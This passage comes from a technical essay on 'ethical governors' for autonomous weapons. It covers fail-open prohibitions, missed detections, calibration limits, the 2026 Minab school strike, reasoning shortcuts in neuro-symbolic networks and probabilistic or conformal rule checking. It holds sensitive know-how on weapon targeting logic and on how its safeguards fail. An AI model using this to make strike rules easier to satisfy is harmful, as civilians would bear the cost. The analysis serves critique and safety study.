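| No | Yes | False | Blocked by the identity check |
| No | No | False | Blocked by the identity check |

The second row covers both a target with no cemetery nearby and a target beside a cemetery that no sensor or map has recorded. The published design doesn't specify how the program handles a missing assertion. But in the convoy demonstration, the governor found no prohibition violated, so "near a cultural landmark" must have been false. Either the evidence module wrote an explicit "no" or the program treated a missing assertion as "no", and in both cases the "no" was based on a failure to find a landmark.

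Engineers distinguish systems that *fail open* from systems that *fail closed*. In a power cut, the electric lock on a fire exit should release and the lock on a bank vault should stay shut. The governor contains both kinds of lock, as its condition for attacking shows when written on one line:

permit = target identified AND NOT hospital AND NOT civilian AND NOT surrender

If the perception software detects nothing, "target identified" is false and the weapon holds fire, so that check fails closed. "Hospital" is also false, which makes "NOT hospital" true, so that check fails open. Adding prohibitions doesn't help, because each new one is also satisfied when nothing is detected.

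A camera that fails completely is fairly safe, because the weapon loses the target too. Partial failure is dangerous, because the weapon still detects a hot, seven-metre truck but not the people in the house behind it.

The 2009 algorithm changes a surrendered or wounded enemy to non-combatant status, and signals friendly forces to take a prisoner, only after a prohibition has blocked the attack. If the camera misses a surrendering enemy's raised hands, no prohibition applies and the program never reaches that step.

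The routine that picks the weapon and release point with the lowest estimated casualties also depends on detections. Suppose a bomb released at point A would hit two civilians the software has detected, and one released at point B would hit five it has missed under a market awning. The estimates are two and zero, so the routine picks B. Choosing the lowest estimate therefore favors release points where the detector has missed people. The prototype's table of acceptable damage also permits any attack with no expected collateral damage, whatever the level of military necessity.

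The prototype uses invented figures for a 500-pound bomb, with a 2,000-foot radius of harm to non-combatants. That circle covers more than a square kilometre. The governor has no record of people inside it who are outside the camera's frame, just as it has no record of people the detector missed.

### Why calibration skips the missing object

A network that has to find objects as well as name them is an *object detector*. It draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a class and a confidence score. Two numbers describe how well it does:

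precision = correct boxes / all boxes drawn

recall = objects found / all objects present

Suppose a set of test pictures shows 100 people, and the detector draws 80 boxes labelled "person", of which 72 are correct. Its precision is 72/80, or 0.90. It missed 28 people, so its recall is 72/100, or 0.72.

Engineers check a detector's calibration with a version of the expected calibration error (ECE) that compares scores with precision. Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, write it as

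D-ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |s_b − π_b|

Here n_b of the n boxes fall in bin b, with average score s_b and precision π_b. The formula uses only boxes that the detector drew, so the 28 missed people do not affect the result.

If all 80 boxes have a score of 0.90, the calibration error is zero. A worse detector that draws only 40 boxes at 0.90, 36 of them correct, also has zero error, although it misses 64 people instead of 28. A developer could even lower the error by deleting a group of badly calibrated boxes, which would reduce recall if any of them were correct.

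Beemelmanns and colleagues developed a calibration method that holds up better when conditions change. It measures how closely the network's internal description of each candidate object resembles those of correctly detected objects in training, and adjusts the temperature for each box accordingly. On data from self-driving cars, it beat the standard corrections in both familiar and changed conditions, with both a camera and a laser scanner. It addresses the weakness that made a single temperature useless under cloud, but if the network forms no candidate box around a person, the method has nothing to adjust. Methods that return a set of possible labels instead of one have the same limit.

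Some misses are easier to fix. Detectors usually produce many boxes with low scores, and the software discards most of them. If the threshold for "a civilian is present" is 0.90, like the one for the target, a box scored 0.50 for "civilian" is discarded and doesn't trigger the prohibition. Under the earlier formula, with a ratio of 99 to 1, the weapon should fire only when the probability of harming a civilian is below 0.01, so a calibrated score of 0.01 should be enough to trigger the prohibition. A designer can therefore demand a high score for facts that permit an attack and accept a very low one for facts that forbid it. This protects people whom the detector found with low scores, but it causes many more false alarms.

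### How often detectors miss people from the air

A person takes up very little of an aerial picture. A camera with a 70-degree field of view, pointed straight down from 100 metres, covers a strip about 140 metres wide. If the picture is 3,840 pixels across, a person half a metre wide spans about 14 of them. Small detectors often shrink the picture to 640 pixels across to save time, which leaves the person about two pixels wide and a seven-metre truck about 32.

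Researchers commonly test detectors on VisDrone, a collection of pictures that drones took over Chinese cities. In published tests, YOLOv8s, a detector small enough for a drone's onboard computer, generally has recall of roughly 0.4 and precision of about 0.5 across ten classes of people and vehicles, at the score threshold that best balances the two. Recall at a threshold of 0.90 would be lower. *Average precision*, which combines precision and recall over all thresholds and runs from 0 to 1, is roughly 0.8 for cars and 0.4 for pedestrians. A weapon with a similar detector would be better at finding vehicles than at finding the people beside them.

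The effect of size is clearer in ordinary photographs. DETR, a 2020 detector whose design Beemelmanns and colleagues build on, had an average precision of 0.61 on objects larger than 96 by 96 pixels and 0.21 on objects smaller than 32 by 32.

The best-known figures on occlusion, where something hides part of the object, come from street scenes taken at car height. Wei Liu and colleagues reported in 2019 that their pedestrian detector missed about 7% of people who were almost fully visible and 49% of those with more than about a third of the body hidden, averaged over a range of false-alarm rates. Larger models, sharper pictures and newer designs have improved on all these numbers, and military detectors may be better still, though armies rarely publish their detectors' recall. Small and half-hidden people will probably remain the hardest to find, and people under fire try to make themselves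 small and hidden.

An overall recall figure doesn't show how misses cluster. Suppose five civilians stand within the blast radius and the detector misses each of them 10% of the time. Detecting any one of them is enough to block the attack, so the prohibition fails only if the detector misses all five. If the misses are independent, that happens with probability 0.1⁵, or once in 100,000 cases. If smoke or a roof hides all five whenever it hides one, the prohibition fails in one case in ten.

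Even a rare shared cause of missed detections removes most of the protection that comes from having several people to detect. If smoke hides a whole group of five in 2% of cases, and independent misses bring each person's total miss rate to 10%, the detector misses all five about once in 50 cases. That is 2,000 times as often as if all misses were independent. Recall for each person is 0.90 either way, so a test that reports only recall doesn't reveal the difference.

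Missed detections undermine the collateral-damage estimate more easily than the prohibition, because the estimate depends on a count. If misses are independent, the detector overlooks at least one of the five in 41% of cases.

### The school in Minab

Organisations that use no governor also make the closed-world assumption. In one documented case, the strike of 28 February 2026 on the school in Minab, the records that the planners consulted did not include the school's protected status. Vals AI later used satellite pictures of the school in its tests. The attack was not autonomous. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, fired two Tomahawk cruise missiles at a location on a target list.

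Outsiders can check parts of the account. Commercial satellite images show a wall between the school and the military compound by 2017, and a football pitch and play markings by 2018, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). A UN fact-finding mission reported in September 2026 that it had reasonable grounds to hold the United States responsible. The mission found no evidence of military use of the school and called it a clearly identifiable civilian object, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission also ruled out a stray missile and concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact.

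The explanation of how the school got onto the list comes mostly from unnamed officials quoted in a Bloomberg investigation that the Los Angeles Times carried. They say the main US targeting database still classified the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst had noticed changes there in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to that database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that staff reviewed the building several times without updating the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input, and its replacement is years behind schedule.

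The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times finding that the planners used pictures about seven years old, which did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the commercial image from 2018, unless the military's pictures were older or less detailed than the report implies.

A governor fed from that database would have wrongly received "the target is a military facility" as true. It would have received nothing about a school, so it would have taken "the target is a school" as false. Neither statement would have come from a classifier, so calibrating one would have changed nothing. Someone in the same military had recorded the changes seven years earlier, but in the wrong place, so the record had no effect.

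Whether artificial intelligence contributed is less certain. The officials say that planners entered the site into Maven with its old classification, and that Maven included it among the recommended targets for the first day. Work on target lists that used to take hours took minutes. The Decoder relays earlier reports that Anthropic's Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets for that day. It is unclear what any of this software did with the Minab entry, and the faulty record would have misled a human planner too. Palantir, which makes Maven, said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon has not confirmed the officials' account. In October it planned to hold its own report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report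 on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The UN mission instead emphasized unverified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site.

According to the officials, some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials could not explain why. If that is right, those staff took the absence of a warning as a sign that the target had passed a check, when no such check may have existed. Cuts had also reduced Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and no member of such a team reviewed the site, though it is unclear whether a review would have caught the mistake. Palantir has since added a function to Maven that searches the underlying intelligence for reasons to disqualify a target, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it has already caught some anomalies. This kind of function would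 help when a note exists in a connected system, but it can't find a note that nobody wrote.

### Adding "unknown" to the rules

The closed-world assumption treats "we don't know" the same as "we looked and found no hospital". The three-valued logic that Stephen Kleene described in 1938 separates them by allowing a statement to be true, false or unknown. Negating an unknown statement gives unknown. Joining two statements with AND gives false if either is false, true if both are true, and otherwise unknown. SQL, the standard language for querying databases, treats missing entries in much the same way.

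For a target whose identity is established, the landmark rule then has three outcomes instead of two:

| What the system knows | Prohibition, closed world | Prohibition, three values |
|---|---|---|
| It has found a landmark | True | True |
| It has searched and found none | False | False |
| It has not searched, or could not see | False | Unknown |

The 2009 algorithm would need little change. It grants permission only when every prohibition evaluates to false, and "unknown" isn't false, so a program that followed this condition literally would refuse the attack in the last row. A program that checked only whether any prohibition was true would permit the attack. The two tests give the same result when every prohibition is either true or false.

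The difficult part is deciding when silence counts as a search. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a civilian is within the blast radius, and the detector, which we assume never raises false alarms, reports nobody. The chance that someone is there depends on its recall in that spot:

| Recall in that spot | Chance that a civilian is there after the detector reports nobody |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.9% |
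| 0.90 | 4% |
| 0.40 | 20% |
| 0 (under a roof) | 30% |

With no recall, silence is no evidence at all. To bring the chance below 1%, the detector needs a recall of almost 0.98 there.

A designer can replace "no civilian has been detected" with a positive statement, such as "the blast area has been searched and is clear". The governor would accept the statement only if the camera had recently covered the whole circle from low enough, with no roof or smoke in the way, and the map was newer than some fixed age. The weapon's height and lens determine how many pixels a person fills, so the governor can calculate whether the camera was low enough without relying on the detector. Smoke and cloud are harder to check for. The overhead encoders that Lehmann and colleagues tested stayed confident under thick cloud, so a network may give no sign that its view is blocked.

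A rule that permits an attack only if the system has classified the area as clear of people fails closed, because it blocks the attack when the system reports nothing. Testers can also measure how often "clear" is wrong. If they know who was there, they can take 1,000 places that the system called clear and count how many had people in them, so the statistics include people the system missed.

The drawback is that some lawful attacks are refused. Suppose a weapon proposes 1,000 attacks, 600 with a good view of the area and 400 with a poor one, and civilians are present in 5% of each group. When civilians are present, the detector finds them 98% of the time with a good view and 78% of the time with a poor one, or 90% of the time overall.

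| View | Proposed attacks | Civilians present | Civilians present and missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 600 | 30 | 0.6 |
| Poor | 400 | 20 | 4.4 |

Under the closed-world assumption, the governor allows about five attacks on civilians. If it blocks every attack when the view is poor, that number falls below one, but it also blocks 380 attacks that would have harmed no civilian, or about 86 for each wrongful attack it prevents. This exchange is narrowly acceptable to someone who considers a wrongful attack 99 times as bad as a missed target, but not to someone who considers it 50 times as bad. If civilians were present in 20% of the poor views, as they might be in a town, the rule would block about 18 attacks that would have harmed no civilian for each wrongful one it prevented.

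Much of a town is under roofs, so a strict version of the rule would forbid nearly every attack on a building. Opponents of autonomous weapons would call that the correct result. A commander might decide the weapon is useless and have the rule switched off, which the 2009 design allows. An enemy could also park under cover near houses so that the answer stays "unknown".

Handing doubtful cases to a person takes time. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours. The Decoder reports that some target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old. If the records for Iran were similar, a rule that treated old imagery as "unknown" would have held up the strike on the school, and probably many others, until someone looked at a newer picture.

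## Symbols that satisfy the rules but mean something else

A network that learned "ambulance" from labelled pictures may miss an ambulance or mistake one for a truck, but the word still refers to ambulances. Some hybrid systems train the network differently, and a predicate can then have the wrong meaning even though the system obeys every rule.

### Training a network through the rules

Labelling everything that matters in a picture takes work, so researchers in *neuro-symbolic AI*, which combines neural networks with logical rules, often train on final answers alone. The network scores the predicates, which these researchers call *concepts*, and the rules turn the scores into a probability for each possible answer. The training program then adjusts the network until the right answers become likely, without checking whether the concept scores are correct.

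The standard example comes from BDD-OIA, a collection of dashcam pictures labeled with the actions that were safe at that moment. One rule says that the car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that confuses pedestrians with red lights. It still gets "stop" right every time, because both require stopping. In a *reasoning shortcut* like this one, the answers are accurate and follow the rules, but the concepts behind them have the wrong meanings.

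Suppose the rule is to stop for a red light or a pedestrian. A picture shows a red light and an empty road, and the network scores "red light" at 0.9 and "pedestrian" at 0.2. If the two scores are independent, the probability of "stop" is 1 − 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.92. A network that swaps the two scores also gives "stop" 0.92. The log-loss is 0.083 in both cases, so training doesn't push the second network towards the first. More pictures with the same rule don't help.

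The confusion becomes dangerous when someone reuses the network with a new rule. For example, a driverless ambulance might be allowed to cross a red light in an emergency if no pedestrian is on the road. If its network labels pedestrians as red lights, the system would output "go" in an emergency even with people in front of the ambulance.

### An illustration with wounded and surrendering soldiers

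The same thing could happen with protected status in war. In a hypothetical case, a developer has thousands of drone pictures of soldiers, each with a lawyer's verdict of "attack" or "hold fire", and trains a network to reproduce these verdicts through a rule that forbids attacking anyone who is wounded or surrendering. The network learns to label both groups "wounded" and still gets every verdict right.

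Later the army finds that lightly wounded soldiers often go on fighting, and it changes the rule. The weapon may now attack a wounded soldier who carries a rifle, but never one who is surrendering. (Both rules are much cruder than the law.)

| Soldier | Network's label | Verdict, old rule | Verdict, new rule | Correct verdict, new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wounded, no rifle | Wounded | Hold fire | Hold fire | Hold fire |
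| Wounded, with a rifle | Wounded | Hold fire | Attack | Attack |
| Surrendering, no rifle | Wounded | Hold fire | Hold fire | Hold fire |
| Surrendering, rifle on his back | Wounded | Hold fire | Attack | Hold fire |

The network has not changed and the new rule is reasonable, but the weapon now attacks a man who is surrendering.

In their overview, Marconato and colleagues point out that shortcuts do no harm when only the accuracy of the answers matters. That holds as long as the rules and the kinds of scene stay the same, but a governor's rules are supposed to change from one mission to the next.

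### Counting the shortcuts

Let g be the true combination of concepts in a scene, β the rules, which turn a combination into an answer, and α the mapping from the true combination to the one that the network outputs. If the network is right, α leaves every combination as it is. Any other α is a shortcut if

β(α(g)) = β(g), for every g in the training data

This makes it possible to count shortcuts before training. Two concepts, "wounded" and "surrendering", have four combinations: neither, only the first, only the second, and both. The old rule allows an attack only for "neither", so a mapping that preserves every verdict must map "neither" to itself. It can send each of the other three combinations to any of those three, giving 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings. One is correct and the other 26 are shortcuts.

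The number of shortcuts grows rapidly as prohibitions are added. Three prohibitions give 7⁷ − 1, or 823,542, shortcuts, and ten give a number with more than 3,000 digits. These totals count the shortcuts that a completely flexible network could learn, but they don't measure how likely training is to produce one.

The number can be brought to zero in several ways:

- **Answers that tell the combinations apart.** A verdict of "attack" or "hold fire" has two values, so it can't separate four combinations. If each picture came with one of four answers (attack, call a medic, take a prisoner, or do both of the last two), every combination would have its own answer and no shortcut would remain. The training pictures must also include every combination.
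- **A less flexible network.** Suppose the input is two pictures, each showing a 0 or a 1, and the answer is whether they differ. A network that reads both pictures together has 15 possible shortcuts. If the developer applies one network to each picture separately, only one is left, which swaps 0 and 1. This doesn't help with a single soldier, because being wounded and surrendering are two facts about the same person.
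- **Direct labels.** Marking enough of the training pictures with their true concepts rules out the mappings that disagree with the marks.

If the count is zero, a network that gives the best possible answers must also have the right concepts, at least with the common ways of combining scores and rules. The proof assumes that data is unlimited and that each picture is clear enough to determine which concepts are present, but smoke over a battlefield breaks the second assumption.

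Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, studied how hard it is to check a set of rules for shortcuts. In one of their examples, a network must tell apart pictures of the digits 0 to 3, knowing only that the first and last digits add up to 3 and so do the middle two. Eight assignments fit, and seven of them are wrong. Labelling the second picture as a 1 leaves two assignments, and also labelling the first leaves one, so two labels are enough to identify all four pictures. In bad cases someone has to label every ambiguous picture. The researchers also proved that checking whether any shortcut exists is coNP-complete, which means no known method is fast for every large set of rules. Their program worked on eight benchmark problems.

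*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes a simpler shortcut that a prohibition can also allow. Take the rule "if a medic is present, hold fire", and suppose most training pictures have no labels, so the network learns mainly by avoiding violations of the rule. It can avoid every violation by always answering "no medic". The prohibition then fails open, as it does whenever the network doesn't report a medic who is present, but here training causes the failure.

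### High confidence in the wrong concepts

Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of Their Reasoning Shortcuts*, found that confidence scores are usually high even for concepts whose meaning the training answers don't determine, which makes the scores a poor warning of this problem. When several meanings fit the answers equally well, training tends to settle on one of them arbitrarily, and the network then gives that one a high score.

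The experiments used four datasets. Two involve adding handwritten digits, one involves judging whether pictures of coloured shapes follow the same pattern, and the fourth is BDD-OIA. In MNIST-Half, one of the digit tasks, the training sums are 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. A network that reads 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3 still gets them all right, since 3 + 2 is 5 and 3 + 3 is 6. But given 3 + 4, it answers 5 instead of 7.

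The trained networks got at least 90% of the familiar sums right while reading only about 43% of the digits correctly. They got almost every new sum of the same digits wrong. On BDD-OIA, the network's F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1, was 0.72 for its driving decisions and 0.34 for its concepts.

The BEARS method replaces the single network with an ensemble. It trains the networks one after another, rewarding each for right answers, for concept scores that differ from the average of the earlier networks, and for spreading its scores out. One network may then label both pedestrians and red lights "red light", while another labels both "pedestrian". For a pedestrian, their average scores are 0.5 for "pedestrian" and 0.5 for "red light". Both networks label green lights correctly, so the average score for a green light stays high. An ordinary ensemble has no reward for differing concept scores,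 and its members often share a shortcut.

The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) for DeepProbLog, a system whose rules make it impossible to give an answer that breaks them.

| What the scores describe | Single network | Ordinary ensemble | BEARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar sums, answers | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Familiar sums, digits | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| New sums, digits | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
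| Driving, all concepts | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Driving, concepts for "forward" and "stop" | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.14 |

The single network's answers were almost perfectly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.02, but the ECE for its digits was 0.69. A developer who measured calibration only on the answers would have approved the network. BEARS made a large difference, but an ECE of 0.58 is still far too high for a threshold of 0.90 to be meaningful. BEARS also lowers confidence in the wrong meanings without correcting them.

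The lower scores can make a governor more dangerous if it rounds them to true or false. Suppose a surrendering soldier gets 0.5 for "wounded" and 0.5 for "surrendering". Both fall below a threshold of 0.90, so no prohibition applies and the governor approves the attack. The overconfident single network would have called him wounded, and the old rule would have spared him. A much lower threshold for facts that forbid an attack would protect him.

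### Newer repairs

Researchers have since tried to represent the same uncertainty about concepts with a single network. NeSyDM, which Emile van Krieken and colleagues published in 2026, predicts concepts step by step, so the value of one can depend on the value of another. Most earlier systems score each concept independently and can't represent "one or the other, but not both". According to the 2026 overview, NeSyDM matches or beats BEARS on calibration and on identifying concepts in unfamiliar data.

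Other work tries to remove shortcuts instead of exposing them. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) follows an approach that ties each concept to a few labelled examples, its prototypes, and scores a new picture by its closeness to them. It illustrates the problem with a network that labels every pair of digits adding up to 10 as an 8 and a 2, which satisfies the rule without identifying the digits. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) instead uses background knowledge about the concepts during training, as a preference that the data can override.

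Prototypes can work as well as full labelling if pictures of different concepts form separate clusters inside the network. Pictures of digits do, but it is less clear that pictures taken from 100 metres up would separate a wounded man lying down from a surrendering man lying down. The overview compares ten families of repair, and researchers have tried four of them on BDD-OIA, including prototypes and direct labelling. None of the four removed all the shortcuts on BDD-OIA, although several did on digits and coloured shapes.

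### Which weapons are exposed

A perception network that learns from labelled objects, separately from the rules, avoids reasoning shortcuts. The Georgia Tech design and the drone in the worked example both keep perception and rules apart in this way.

Such a network may still rely on the wrong features. In 2016, Marco Ribeiro and colleagues showed this by deliberately training a classifier on photographs of wolves in snow and huskies without it. The classifier labelled any dog in snow a wolf. If nearly all the ambulances in a military collection stand on paved roads, the network may learn to recognize the road instead of the ambulance. This error would show up in tests on pictures of ambulances in fields, but not on held-out pictures from the same collection. Vision-language models can ignore the picture entirely. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026) reports that such models often gave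 confident driving advice when they were given no image.

A network trained on engagement decisions through the rules is fully exposed to this problem, and one that starts with good labels can still lose the intended meanings of its symbols in later tuning. Suppose an army has a well-trained detector and a log of cases in which human operators approved or refused an attack, and a developer tunes the detector until the governor's verdicts match the log. In one case, the operator refused an attack on a minibus that the governor would have approved. Tuning can fix the mismatch by raising the minibus's score for "ambulance", which is enough to change the verdict. After enough such cases, "ambulance" means something like "vehicle that operators don't attack".

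Operators' mistakes also pass into the predicate. If operators approved strikes on several real ambulances, tuning on those decisions would lower the "ambulance" score for similar vehicles. The rule against attacking ambulances would stay the same but stop applying to the ambulances that most needed it. Decision logs are convenient training data because they accumulate without extra work. Armies don't publish how they train targeting networks, so outsiders can't tell whether any weapon learns this way.

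### Why testing the verdicts misses the fault

By definition, a shortcut leaves every training answer unchanged. However many new scenes of the same kinds a tester runs through the old rule, the network that merges "surrendering" into "wounded" will give the same verdicts as a correct one. Neither a list of the verdicts for every combination of predicates nor a mathematical proof that the weapon never fires when "surrendering" is true would reveal the fault, because both are correct and the fault is in what their words refer to.

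Testers have to check the concepts themselves, either by comparing them with the labels on test pictures or by checking the governor's reason for each refusal against the video. A refusal marked "Blocked: wounded" when the video shows a man with his hands up would reveal the error. Without labels, testers can train several networks from different starting points and compare their concept scores. Disagreement points to a shortcut, but agreement doesn't rule one out.

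The developer can rename the concepts if the network has only swapped them, but renaming doesn't help if it has merged them, as in the illustration, because its output no longer separates the two groups.

### What labelling the concepts costs

An army has the staff to do the clerical work. At five seconds per predicate, marking ten predicates true or false in each of 100,000 pictures would take one person about 1,400 hours, or most of a working year.

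Getting the right pictures is harder. In the worst case, ruling out every shortcut requires labelled examples of every combination of concepts, because a flexible network can fit the labelled combinations and go wrong on the rest. BDD-OIA's 21 concepts have about two million combinations. Many of the combinations that matter in war are rare. For example, few armies have many aerial pictures of wounded men surrendering.

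The labels can also be wrong. *VLMs Guided Interpretable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that BDD-OIA's human labels were often vague or inaccurate. One label was "traffic light is green" for a picture with no traffic light. The paper uses large vision-language models to write better descriptions. But the 2026 overview warns that such models can get even basic concepts wrong, and models of this kind marked ambulances as military targets in Vals AI's tests.

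Labelling the most doubtful concepts first reduces the number of labels needed. In the experiment with coloured shapes, Marconato and colleagues used BEARS to choose which objects a person should label. After 50 labels, the network identified more than 90% of concepts correctly, while accuracy levelled off at about 75% when objects were chosen at random or by the single network's own scores. Drone pictures are harder to label than coloured shapes, because even an expert may not be able to tell whether a man on the ground is wounded, surrendering or taking cover.

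## Rules that keep the uncertainty or refuse to decide

Careful labelling can give a predicate the right meaning, but a governor that rounds each score to true or false still discards the uncertainty. Researchers have built rule checkers that calculate with the scores, others that consider every label consistent with the image, and planners that observe again before acting. None of these designs corrects a predicate that has the wrong meaning. Marconato and colleagues stress that a new architecture alone can't prevent reasoning shortcuts, so all of these designs still need the predicate "surrendering" to mean that a person is surrendering.

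### Adding up possible worlds

*Probabilistic logic* keeps the rules and gives every fact a probability. *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) connects an existing probabilistic logic programming language to neural networks and uses the network's softmax scores as the probabilities of the facts.

The program then considers every *possible world*, meaning every way of marking the facts true or false. It works out the probability of each world and adds up those in which the rule holds. Suppose a rule permits an attack if the target is a combatant, is not surrendering and has no civilian nearby. The network scores "combatant" at 0.97, "surrendering" at 0.04 and "civilian nearby" at 0.05. If the three facts are independent, the probability of each world is a simple product:

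| World | Calculation | Probability | Attack permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combatant, not surrendering, no civilian | 0.97 × 0.96 × 0.95 | 0.8846 | Yes |
| Combatant, not surrendering, civilian nearby | 0.97 × 0.96 × 0.05 | 0.0466 | No |
| Combatant, surrendering, no civilian | 0.97 × 0.04 × 0.95 | 0.0369 | No |
| Combatant, surrendering, civilian nearby | 0.97 × 0.04 × 0.05 | 0.0019 | No |
| Not a combatant (four worlds together) | 1 − 0.97 | 0.0300 | No |

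The probability that the rule permits the attack is therefore 0.885. A governor that applied a threshold of 0.90 to each predicate separately would have marked "combatant" true and the other two false, and approved the attack. The probabilistic governor combines the uncertainty in all three predicates and refuses, because 0.885 is below the same threshold.

DeepProbLog's answer depends entirely on the network's scores. Suppose the real probability of a civilian nearby is 0.2, but the network gives 0.001. The program computes 0.97 × 0.96 × 0.999, or 0.93, and approves the attack. With the correct probability, it would have computed 0.745. The rules can't expose the mistake, because DeepProbLog treats the network as a black box that supplies numbers.

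An error of 0.199 in the score became an error of 0.185 in the answer, because the program multiplies an error in one fact by the product of the other factors, here 0.93. A strict governor approves only when all the factors are close to 1, which is also when the largest share of an error reaches the answer.

Missed objects remain a problem too. In ProbLog, the language that DeepProbLog extends, a statement that no fact or rule supports is false in every possible world. If a program has one fact per detected person, a civilian the detector missed adds nothing to the sum, just as under the closed-world assumption.

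A program that uses probabilistic rules also refuses more often as the list of prohibitions grows. Suppose the target is certainly lawful and each prohibition has a remaining 0.001 probability of applying. With ten prohibitions the program computes 0.999¹⁰, or 0.9900, which just passes a threshold of 0.99. An eleventh lowers the result to 0.9891, and the weapon holds fire. A governor with hard labels would treat all eleven as false and approve. The probabilistic calculation is correct if the scores are right, but it gives a commander who wants the weapon to fire a reason to switch some prohibitions off.

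### When the facts depend on each other

Multiplying the scores is right only if the facts are independent given the picture, so that learning one would not change the probabilities of the others. Under this assumption, a network needs to supply only 20 numbers for 20 facts; otherwise, the program may need a probability for each of about a million worlds. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (2025) notes that DeepProbLog and two other common systems, NeurASP and Scallop, all assume independence.

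For a rule like the one above, assuming independence does little harm at the moment of decision. If the scores are accurate, the true probability lies between 0.88 and 0.95, depending on how the mistakes overlap, and independence gives 0.885, near the bottom of that range. The same is true of any rule that joins its conditions with AND. If the product of the scores is at least 0.99, the separate chances of error add up to no more than about 0.01005, so the true probability can't be below 0.9899.

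Rules that accept any one of several pieces of evidence are riskier. Suppose a rule counts a target as military if either the camera or the heat sensor supports it, and each piece of evidence has a probability of 0.90. Treating the two as independent gives a combined probability of 1 − 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.99. But if the sensors always make the same mistakes, such as misidentifying a burnt-out bus, the correct probability is 0.90. A governor with a threshold of 0.99 would then approve ten times as many mistakes as its designers intended.

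The best-known criticism concerns training. Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, use a traffic light that can't be red and green at once. With independent scores, the probability that a picture obeys this rule is

1 − p(red) × p(green)

Suppose the network gives red and green a score of 0.5 each for an unclear picture. The rule then holds with probability 0.75. Training pushes this number towards 1, which it can reach only if one of the scores falls to zero. The network therefore learns to rule out one colour, although the picture contained no evidence against it. The right answer would be "red or green, equally likely, never both", but two independent scores can't express that.

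Van Krieken and colleagues proved that this happens with logical rules in general. An independent network satisfies a rule perfectly only when it is certain about enough facts to guarantee the rule. They also showed that the best solutions are usually far apart, which makes them hard to find in training. A weapon might have a rule that nobody can be attacking and surrendering at once. Training on unlabelled, ambiguous pictures could then drive the score for "surrendering" to zero in some of them for no good reason.

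Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025) dispute this criticism in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*. They argue that the false certainty comes from applying these methods improperly, and that researchers have wrongly blamed independence for it. Either way, the problem arises when rules are used in training. A network trained on labelled pictures, like the one in the worked example, avoids it and keeps only the smaller risk in the final multiplication.

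*Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) also describes independence as a modelling choice and lists several kinds of system that represent links between facts. Wu and Yu use such links for their table-top robot, whose software includes the rule that a block with another block on top of it isn't clear. A simpler way is to mix several independent models, as BEARS does with its ensemble. Suppose a man on the ground is certainly either wounded or surrendering, with equal chances. A single model that gives each a probability of 0.5 and treats them as independent gives a probability of 0.25 that he is neither and the attack is permitted. A mixture in which one model is sure he is wounded and the other is sure he is surrendering gives the correct probability, zero.

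Exact calculation gets slow for large sets of rules. Marra and colleagues explain that summing over worlds is a counting problem with no known fast general method. They add that engineers can prepare the rules in a form that makes each later sum quick, but this form may grow exponentially. Ten predicates have only 1,024 worlds, so a small governor can calculate exactly. For larger ones, some algorithms keep a guaranteed lower and upper bound on the answer and tighten them until time runs out. A governor could approve as soon as the lower bound passes its threshold and refuse as soon as the upper bound falls below it. If time runs out with the threshold between the bounds, it should refuse. But the bounds surround the number that the scores imply, even if the scores are wrong, so in the earlier example they would converge on 0.93 as readily as on 0.745.

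### Returning a set of labels

*Conformal prediction* takes less on trust. It returns a set of possible labels that contains the right one at a chosen average rate, called the *coverage*, whether or not the network's scores are calibrated. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models*, set out the standard recipe. With numbers added for the drone in the worked example, it goes like this:

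1. Choose the coverage, say 99%.
2. Collect labelled pictures that the network did not train on, say 999 of them.
3. For each picture, compute its *strangeness*, which is 1 minus the score that the network gave the correct label.
4. Sort the 999 values and take the 990th smallest, because 990 is 99% of 1,000 (the held-out pictures plus the new one). Suppose it is 0.96.
5. For a new picture, keep every label whose strangeness would be 0.96 or less, which means every label that scores at least 0.04.

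The drone's scores were 0.926 for military truck, 0.046 for ambulance and 0.028 for civilian lorry. The set is therefore {military truck, ambulance}. A cautious governor permits an attack only if its rules permit it for every label in the set. Its rules forbid attacks on ambulances, so it refuses.

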